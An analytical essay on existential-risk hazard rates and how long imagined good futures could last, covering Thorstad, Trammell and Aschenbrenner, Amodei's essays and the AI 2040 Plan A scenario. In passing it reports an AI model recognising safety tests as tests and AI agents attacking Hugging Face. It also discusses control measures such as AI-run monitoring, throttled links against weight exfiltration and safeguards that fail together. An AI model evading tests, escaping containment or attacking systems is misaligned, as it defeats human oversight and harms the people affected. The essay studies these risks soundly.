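These values match Thorstad's table, but in the text he mistakenly writes that a later risk of 0.1% per century makes the cut worth 160 centuries, when the formula gives 16. A value of 160 requires a later risk of 0.01% per century, or about one in a million a year.

A utopia needs much less than this. If later risk is 1% per century, a world has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but the cut in Thorstad's example is worth less than two centuries. So Thorstad could be right that reducing existential risk lacks astronomical value even if a thousand-year utopia, once it existed, would be likely to last. The risk would have to fall twentyfold from his 20%, or two-hundredfold to give a world the same chance of lasting 10,000 years.

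The length of the perilous period affects the odds of reaching the good world, but not how long that world then lasts. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two such centuries and an 11% chance of getting through ten.

### Small changes that turn out to be large

Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that authors can hide how far risk must fall by talking about cumulative risk. His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines Earth supporting a billion people for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives. Bostrom says lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

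The multiplication behind Bostrom's figure is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century can be at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many pessimists accept for this century. Bostrom's figure would hold if later centuries carried almost no risk, so it also depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

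The same confusion can make a utopia look easier to protect than it is. A world with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year has a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Raising that chance to 1% requires cutting the annual risk by more than half for all 10,000 years, even though it sounds like a small improvement.

People alive today can do little about most of those years. Thorstad therefore describes long-term safety as a problem of coordination between generations. If humanity aims for a risk of one in a million per century, a single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds about as much risk as 100,000 centuries at the target. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none can punish a careless successor. A utopia's safety depends on later generations as well as its founders.

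Thorstad's complaint about background risk concerns the other dangers that a safety programme leaves in place. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable figures, it would save a year of human life for 12.5 cents, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad calculates that the price rises to $50 if the total existential risk is 20% per century, because something else would probably end humanity long before the million years were up. If the programme works only in this century, the price is $250. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

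People who stress how high existential risk is may be weakening their own case, because the more dangerous they make the world sound, the more they need a reason to expect that it will become safe.

### Reasons to doubt a permanent fall

Most pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people more power to destroy. Thorstad points out that technology will keep advancing, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why protection would overtake destructive power and stay ahead.

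One explanation for a lasting fall in risk is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that people had gained power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as prudence and patience. Bostrom writes that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century. Thorstad objects that none of them shows how such changes could reduce risk as much as their arguments require. Some countries have made their politics a little more patient by appointing commissioners to protect future generations, but he expects that voters would reject a government far more patient than they are. He also doubts that settling other planets would soon protect anyone from misaligned AI or engineered pathogens.

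In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false. The later paper concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. That is easier to defend, because finding weaknesses in a few explanations for a fall in risk doesn't show that risk will stay high.

He also doesn't assess the explanation that matters most for futures after AGI, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but says it is too difficult to address in the space of a paper. His objections therefore don't refute a depiction in which AI keeps the world safe, though its author still has to show that the AI would do so.

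### Whether wealth buys safety

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for a fall in risk comes from economics, and was made by Leopold Aschenbrenner in a 2020 paper. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Existential risk might therefore rise for a time and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found evidence that pollution follows it, increasing as countries industrialise and declining once they are rich.

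Thorstad has two main objections. The first is that Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of the danger, while people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens blame technology. More spending may not make new technology safe, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. The second is that Aschenbrenner assumed society divides its resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country receives only part of the benefit of global safety and would rather let others pay.

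Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model in their 2024 version, and they believe that it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. In the new model, technology is the source of the danger. A society with technology level A could consume an amount A, but it chooses to consume only a fraction x. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

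k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how fast danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. Two conditions decide whether the society can last forever. The first is that β must be greater than α, so that people can use technological progress to make themselves safer without consuming less than before.

The other condition is that γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, must be greater than 1, as many economic studies suggest it is. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero even under the best policy. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls, but too slowly to give the society any chance of surviving forever.

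Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a society whose technology improves by 2% a year. Its risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then begins to fall. The society has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The risk eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so most of the danger lies in the next few centuries. If the society survived five more centuries, its chance of surviving forever would be above 90%.

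The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers behind it to match a widely cited estimate of today's risk, and others so that the risk would start to fall at a convenient point on a graph. In their equation, people can also push the risk as close to zero as they like by giving up enough consumption. In a real society, some background risk might remain however much people gave up.

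Safety in this example also requires people to give up a growing share of what they could consume. Once the society starts to hold back, the fraction it consumes shrinks by at least 1.2% a year. Two centuries later, people would be giving up more than nine-tenths of their possible consumption, although they would still be getting richer in the long run. An author who relies on this mechanism should be able to depict a very rich society that gives up most of what it could have.

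The new version answers Thorstad's objection about the source of the danger better than his objection about policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still assume the best possible policy, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure could overturn their results. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter named Carl argues that fear of being conquered can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling. Wealth may make people willing to pay for safety, but rival governments would still need a way to stop endangering one another.

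### World governance

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that humanity will probably unite under global institutions if it survives long enough, and that this would bring a lasting fall in extinction risk. The institutions could form a single world state or a close union of countries. Either would settle disputes, make war between great powers much less likely, and help countries cooperate.

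Much of the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI comes from rivalry, which leads governments to build weapons quickly and neglect safety. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler expect world governance to reduce such rivalry, deal with countries that rely on others to provide global safety, and create enough trust for risky joint projects such as asteroid defence.

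Thorstad had already considered unity and found it too weak. He reasoned that a government responsible for 5% of the world's people has a twentieth as much reason to prevent extinction as a government of everyone would, so unification could strengthen that reason at most twentyfold. Jebari and Adler reply that unification would help mainly by ending wars and arms races, which doesn't depend on how many citizens a government cares about. This is a good reply. Even a factor of twenty would also matter a lot for a utopia. If the risk itself fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the world would have about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

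They are less convincing on whether world governance will arrive. They draw on three schools of thought in international relations:

- Some realists, who emphasise how states compete for security, think nuclear weapons make the competition so dangerous that states will eventually accept a common authority or strong mutual controls.
- Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and states will keep struggling for recognition until a world state guarantees it, and guesses that this will take about 200 years.
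- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together.

Jebari and Adler cite the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022 as evidence that political union might take centuries rather than millennia. Fifty years of growing trade is weak support for that forecast. They also discuss John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that powerful states use institutions for their own ends and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. They reply that modern weapons can reach across oceans, but they leave the argument about institutions to others.

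They think world governance would make the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, survivable, but they don't claim it would protect humanity for a billion years. They also say it is hard to predict how much risk would fall, so they don't establish the twentyfold reduction that a thousand-year utopia might need. On whether the system would last, they mostly rely on theorists who believe it would be stable.

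Jebari and Adler also count only extinction. A world government that became a permanent tyranny would end a utopia even if it killed no one, and there would be no foreign power to resist it. If this had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the utopia would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if its government prevented every other disaster.

### Running out of dangerous discoveries

Risk might also fall because no dangerous technologies are left to discover. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy the civilisation that draws them. If the urn contains a limited number of dangerous balls, a civilisation that survives them all faces no further risk from new discoveries.

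Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine models in which the risk to humanity's survival comes from developing technology. In one simple version, each doubling of the technology level carries the same risk. If that risk is 1% and ten doublings remain, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether they take a century or 10,000 years. If the doublings never end and never become safer, humanity will eventually fail to survive one. Nobody knows how many dangerous discoveries remain, so the argument shows only that the risk from new discoveries could run out.

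An imagined society that has completed its science would still have to control the dangerous knowledge it already has. Nuclear weapons stayed dangerous after physicists finished inventing them, and knowledge of how to make a pathogen could spread to more people long after the research ended. A society that stops inventing while its existing technology carries a constant yearly risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that some technological growth usually minimises the total risk, because growth can improve protection and make people more willing to pay for it.

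### Uncertainty about the rate

The remaining reply to Thorstad doesn't require an explanation of why risk would fall. He treats the hazard rate as known, but Ord and Shulman have pointed out that uncertainty about the rate makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose a future world is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 1% a year or 0.001% a year. Its chance of lasting 500 years is 0.7% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one, which averages to about 50%. Averaging the two rates first would give roughly 0.5% a year, and a chance of only 8%. Anyone who gives serious weight to the lower rate should therefore think the world has a real chance of lasting.

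In Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at every constant rate of risk, so it is still worth fv when the rate is unknown. Uncertainty about the rate therefore doesn't defend the claim he set out to attack. It makes the expected future much longer, but in most of the cases where the future is long, this century was already fairly safe, so there is less risk to cut.

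The 50% describes someone's uncertainty about which of two very different worlds they are considering, one of which will almost certainly fail within 500 years. It doesn't make any particular world safe. To claim a 90% chance that a depicted world would last 500 years, an author would have to be about 90% sure that it had the lower rate. That confidence would have to come from something in the world itself, such as its institutions, its defences or the AI systems that protect it.

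## Worlds set within a few decades of AGI: the Future of Life Institute contest and Amodei's essays

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a contest for hopeful descriptions of the year 2045. Two years later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay about how good the first five to ten years after AGI could be. Both end within a few decades of the present, so they could come true even if the yearly risk were far too high for a world that has to last 1,000 years. Amodei also hopes democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting one, which would require a much lower yearly risk.

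### A contest with peace in its rules

The rules of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* required every entry to assume that by 2045 AGI has existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China have kept "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", and, despite "ongoing challenges", "there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes". Teams from 44 countries, 144 in all, competed for up to $100,000. Each team submitted a timeline of events from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video.

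The worlds had to be plausible and consistent, but they didn't have to be likely. The institute wanted to counter the gloom of most fiction about the future, and it hoped that detailed routes to a good world would inspire real projects. A rule against catastrophe before 2045 suits that purpose, but it also means that the entries' safe arrival in 2045 is no evidence about the odds of getting there.

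Even as a forecast, 23 years without a catastrophe would be a modest claim. A world with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 79% chance of going 23 years without one, and at 3% a year the chance is still about 50%.

How hard the rule is to satisfy depends on what counts as a major war, which it doesn't define. If it means a war as deadly as the Second World War, Clauset's figures give an 88% chance of avoiding one for 23 years, even if the risk of war never fell after 1945. If it means any war between states with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which his data show about once every 13 years, the chance is 17%. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in the first year of the contest's timeline, began a war that has passed that threshold. The organisers presumably meant a larger war.

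One contestant told a Future of Life Institute podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in the story and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The contestant did expect humanity to survive, but only because AGI would probably develop more slowly. This view concerns transition risk and doesn't address how dangerous the years after 2045 would be.

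### What kept the peace in the winning worlds

The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a podcast series about the eight winning entries, presents the world of 2045 as having "averted climate disaster, major wars and the risks from advanced Artificial Intelligence". In worlds where rival powers still have armies and developers are still building new AI systems, the dangers of war and AI remain, and the risk over later centuries depends on whether those worlds' institutions keep working.

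Core Central won second prize for a team from two research centres at Cambridge, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The AGI in this world is a single system that deals with people through avatars, friendly humanoid machines that work as teachers, doctors and therapists. The avatars have their own personalities but exchange information with the core almost constantly. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about this world discusses whether one AI system for everyone would take humanity beyond nation states.

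Such a system could reduce rivalry between governments, but it would also be vulnerable to common-cause failure. One corrupted update could reach every classroom and hospital at once, with no separate system to detect the error. The team, quoted by CSER, says it tried to imagine a future in which this arrangement is in place and broadly benefits humanity. The AI's good behaviour is a premise of the story, and the team adds that its world still has many problems.

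In another winning world, To Light, AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangerous systems before their release. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world presents the process as a way to unite against AI risk. Inspection is easier to assess than a benevolent AI because its value depends on how many dangerous systems get past it. Suppose developers finish ten major systems a year, one in 1,000 of these would permanently seize power if released, and inspectors catch 95% of the dangerous ones. With these invented numbers, the hazard rate is 0.05% a year. The chance of a disaster over five years is only one in 400, so in 2045 the inspectors would probably have missed none. The world would still have only a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To raise that to 90%, the inspectors would have to catch 99% of dangerous systems, and keep doing so as the systems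 became more capable.

Peace Through Prophecy relies on new methods of governance that help people coordinate. The Future of Life Institute describes a shift towards closer and more empowered communities, with uneven progress and many setbacks, in which people's own interests lead them to a better future. Self-interest is a better reason to expect lasting peace than a single benevolent machine, because people have less motive to overturn an arrangement that serves them. But it works only on people who care about those interests. An accident or a small group that wanted to destroy such a world could still end it.

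### Amodei's decade after powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes "what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right". He dislikes the term AGI, and by powerful AI he means something close to it but stronger, which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sets aside when it will arrive and concentrates on the five to ten years afterwards.

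In that time, Amodei expects biology to make the progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. People would defeat most diseases, cure or prevent most mental illness, and lift billions out of poverty. He thinks the rate of discovery in biology depends heavily on the number of talented researchers, so adding millions of artificial ones should speed it up.

Amodei is much less confident about peace. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because AI can help both sides in a conflict and gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Unlike the contest's organisers, he doesn't assume peace but proposes a way to achieve it.

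His plan is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, building AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

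The contest's rules preserve a balance between great powers, while Amodei wants one coalition to win. Rivals in an uneasy balance can go to war in any year, and a coalition without rivals can abuse its power at any time, with nobody able to stop it.

### How the democracies might keep their lead

The strategy needs only a temporary lead at first. Amodei then suggests that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", which could "optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberal democracy had won its contest with other systems. Earlier in the essay, Amodei cites Fukuyama's prediction as one that has not come true, and says the world seems headed for a second cold war. By his own account, then, the period that began in 1991 lasted about 33 years. A single case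 can't give a reliable rate, but this one gives no reason to expect a democratic advantage to last a thousand years.

*Machines of Loving Grace* contains little about how the coalition would keep its lead. Amodei is clearer in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where the most concrete part of the plan, denying chips to autocracies, looks temporary. He writes that this would delay them, but he doesn't think "anything more than a few years is possible", because they will eventually make their own.

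A lead in AI might instead keep growing if each generation of AI helps design the next. Amodei gives this as a reason to prevent an authoritarian country from taking the lead, but it would help a democratic coalition in the same way. The lead would probably shrink if AI research ran out of large improvements, because other countries would then have time to catch up.

The most promising route is for adversaries to join the coalition and become democracies. Their later progress in AI would then no longer threaten it, so it wouldn't need a permanent technical lead. Amodei suggests this could happen because richer, healthier and better educated people tend to support democracy, and because AI could get information past censors and help dissidents organise. He still expects "a long and protracted fight" with no assured victory. Even if adversaries did join and democratise, democratic governments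 could later fall, and a country that had joined only because it was outmatched might leave once it was strong enough.

The coalition could also fail from within. In the January essay, Amodei compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body it protects. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without others to carry out their orders. He wants democracies to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens, and suggests that branches of government besides the executive might help oversee the weapons. These protections would matter more if the coalition's lead lasted.

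Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Even if he is wrong, the strategy has a weakness, because superiority over rivals does not protect the coalition from its own AI. In the January essay, Amodei acknowledges that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

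### How much a short horizon claims

Amodei's best defence is that he writes about a decade at most, not centuries. He calls his predictions guesses, and he leaves out uploading human minds into computers because it would probably take longer than that. The contest's organisers could defend themselves in the same way, since their story ends in 2045.

The table shows that a world can get through periods this short without a very low hazard rate. The implied rates again assume a 90% chance of getting through the period, and the last two columns show what would happen if each rate continued.

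| Period | Years | Implied hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest's minimum time with AGI | 5 | 2.1% | 12% | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| Amodei's longest horizon | 10 | 1.0% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| The contest's full timeline | 23 | 0.46% | 63% | 1% |
| "Eternal 1991", taken as 1,000 years | 1,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

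A world could therefore have a 90% chance of getting through Amodei's decade well and still have only about a one in three chance of lasting a century. This doesn't undermine his medical predictions, because a cure for a disease is valuable even if civilisation later collapses, and his case for faster biology doesn't depend on how long the peace lasts.

The defence is weaker for the coalition, because an "eternal 1991" would last longer than ten years. Amodei hedges the phrase with "may be able to" and "could optimistically", so he is expressing a hope. Even so, Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the essay as envisioning AI that perhaps even secures "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Amodei also recommends the strategy as his best current guess at how to protect democracy, so anyone deciding whether to follow it needs to know what happens if the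 coalition loses its lead. If the lead disappeared after three years, the world would return to something like the contest's uneasy balance, but with much more powerful weapons on every side.

Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* with an argument that also extends beyond a decade. He thinks fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy win in the long run because they result from many small decisions that pull people to the same side. He writes that humanity was already headed toward the rule of law and democracy, "at least as a statistical tendency". If he is right, a fallen democracy would tend to recover, so many dictatorships would interrupt a utopia rather than end it, and the hazard rate would be considerably lower.

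Amodei's January essay gives a strong reason to doubt that the historical tendency towards democracy would survive AI. That tendency may have depended on the fact that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A ruler with AI police and soldiers would not have that problem, and Amodei warns of a totalitarian state from which citizens "can't escape".

### A passage or a continuing danger

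*The Adolescence of Technology* takes its title from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage". He imagines species on thousands of worlds facing the same test. Each either passes and builds the society described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, or succumbs to slavery and destruction. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. His view resembles the time of perils hypothesis, applied to AI and compressed into a few years.

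But several of the dangers he describes would not end with the passage. He worries that AI could give ordinary people a virologist's skill, so that someone who wants to kill on a huge scale would be able to. "Even if this motive is extremely rare, it only has to materialize once", he writes, and he adds up the risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". His reasoning resembles Sotos's model of many dangerous actors, and it would still apply after those few years. If 100 million people had such access, keeping the hazard rate at 0.01% a year would require each person's yearly chance of causing an ending event to be at most one in a trillion. Most attacks would fall far short of an ending event, but safeguards would still have to keep the chance per person that low.

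Those safeguards need continual upkeep. Anthropic runs software that detects and blocks help with biological weapons, and on some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei notes that not every company has such filters, and those that do could save money by removing them. He also expects biological defence to lag behind attack, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise vaccination and treatment. He allows that future technology might reverse this, which would lower the risk over time, but he doesn't count on it.

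Having many AI systems might not provide much protection either, because they may be less able than people to keep one another in check. Amodei argues that AI companies share training methods, which "may fail in a correlated way", and that most systems might derive from a few base models. In that case, a single flaw could corrupt the systems that were supposed to restrain the bad ones.

AI could also permanently remove an old source of stability. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. Once AI can do nearly all the work, governments and rich owners can manage without most citizens, and that will still be true a century later. He proposes taxes and philanthropy to limit the concentration of wealth, and hopes that AI itself will help people restructure the economy. To keep the political danger low, whatever replaces the public's economic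 power would have to last as long as the new economy.

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he favoured a slight moderation in pace. By September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve AI more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his two reasons: AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

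This later proposal addresses both the danger of the transition to powerful AI and the danger that continues after it. According to The Indian Express, Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, which makes sense if the hardest problem is getting past one threshold. But he also wants "permanent" outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. They would check that companies follow the safety practices they claim to follow, both during training and on finished models. Such an institution could keep the yearly risk low after the transition. Amodei reported in January that an Anthropic model had recognised some of its safety tests as tests, a problem the evaluators would have to deal with.

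In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a throw of cosmic dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This is a fair warning against treating a constant hazard rate as a law of nature. People can lower the rate, but the world stays safe only if their successors keep it low, including those who have never seen an AI disaster and are tired of the effort of preventing one.

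In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, interprets Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk "very small" without much reliance on international coordination. Lifland doubts this because he thinks a very small risk would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. He may be too pessimistic about how fast safety research can go, but if he is right about the time needed, a lead of a few years would not be enough.

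Even a very small risk would add up if it recurred with every new generation of AI. At 1% per generation, with a generation every two years, a world would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century.

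## AI 2040: Plan A, a treaty followed by a handover to AI

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had already described how an American and Chinese slowdown might work in *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this strategy Plan A and recommends it, but doesn't predict that it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

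*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the ground rules of the scenario, some of which he wrote. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America. The happy ending is therefore not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But *AI 2040: Plan A* argues at length for the arrangements that lead to that ending, so they can be questioned like those of any other plan.

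### From the agreement to the pause

In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI in the late 2020s, and China accepts. China shares the United States' fears about AI. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Since neither country trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both cheat as much as they can. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment for the data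 centres doesn't exist yet, but Astral Codex Ten expects it would take only a year or two to develop.

The world stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Training then resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires companies to publish how they build their most advanced systems. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the one exception is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which companies keep secret. Anyone who had the weights could strip out the safeguards, and a terrorist might then use the model to design a pathogen.

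In the early 2030s the United States and China jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability, and in the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Economic output roughly doubles every year, only 8% of Americans still have paid work, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest.

During the pause, billions of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. People don't have to trust them yet, because they run in data centres with such slow outside connections that copying their weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries also watch them and report suspicious behaviour to people. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. It is unclear whether the treaty could last that long.

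### A treaty that its authors expect to lose

"AI 2040: Plan A" states that "treaties can't last forever". Its main example is START, a series of nuclear weapons agreements between the United States and Russia that fell apart after about thirty years. Astral Codex Ten adds the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years".

A treaty with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 10 years, but only a 22% chance of lasting 50. A member of the Plan A team is more pessimistic, and in the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040 at about 50%. If the deal begins in 2030, that is about 6.7% a year.

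| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

START and the Iran deal lasted about 32 years in total before ending, which suggests a similar failure rate of about 6% a year. But two cases can't establish a rate, and Alexander chose these two because they failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has been in force since 1970. Even at a failure rate of 1% a year, the AI treaty would probably not last a century.

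Kokotajlo expects the arrangement to be closer than an ordinary treaty. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He also thinks countries have more reason for restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, because their own AIs may turn on them. The wartime alliance is good evidence that rivals can work together, but it is less reassuring about how long they would continue, because it broke down soon after Germany's defeat.

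The second reason for haste is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors don't find. "AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that China has hidden as many as it can and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. It calculates that the secret project would take more than a decade, because it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The team member who commented on Zvi's post gives such a project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by 2040.

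One reader asked why cheats would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, especially when everyone publishes their methods. The team answers that progress depends mainly on computing power. Under Plan A, governments also try to get most improvements from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a secret project could copy an algorithm but not a giant data centre. Team members expect lie detectors and better monitoring to expose any remaining project by 2040. If the team is wrong about computing power, the 10% estimate is far too low.

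Training also requires less computing power over time. A system that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only the equipment of a university department, and inspectors couldn't then find every place where someone might train it. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic predicts that researchers will find an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict what they may publish. Another participant points out that if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the deal would survive only if both were too afraid of their own AI to try. Restricting publication might delay the problem, but it wouldn't make a treaty that depends on counting chips last for centuries.

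The last reason appears in Astral Codex Ten but not in the scenario's main text. The risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters continue while the world waits for safe AI. As alignment research makes AI safer, each further year of delay brings less benefit, until these other risks outweigh it. Alexander thinks this would take decades, not centuries.

This comparison should also include the risk that the treaty collapses. Suppose the chance of collapse is 6.7% a year and 30% of collapses end in catastrophe. Another year of waiting then carries about a 2% risk of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if that year's research cuts the chance of a disastrous handover by more than two percentage points. Research might easily achieve that early in the pause, but after twenty years the entire remaining risk of a disastrous handover might be below 2%, in which case waiting another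 year would not be worthwhile.

People who expect a treaty to last have less reason to hurry. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an alternative called Plan S, which stops the development of more capable AI altogether. It is sympathetic to Plan S and says that anyone who thinks the deal would be stable should lean towards it. Its objection, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that even a well-run version might collapse "within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Much of the disagreement between the two plans is therefore about how likely the treaty is to collapse in any given year.

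### What happens if the deal collapses

If the treaty collapsed, any ending event would come from the race that followed, not from the collapse itself. That race could be faster than the one the treaty stopped, because the world would have been building data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks there might be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains why this matters more to people who thought the original race was less dangerous. If that race was 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk was only 10%, because limited computing power would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could raise it greatly, and Plan A could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried it.

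The remedy in "AI 2040: Plan A" is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal ends, each country destroys its own chips before the other can take them. Davidson adds that the American chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if this system and the monitoring are both reliable, and if secret projects are a serious enough threat to justify the hurry.

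The arrangement reduces the harm from a collapse, but it could also cause one. A false alarm might lead one side to cut off the other's chips, and by the mid-2030s most of the economy would depend on them. The arrangement would also need domestic political support. Zvi quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is "a soft target for the US".

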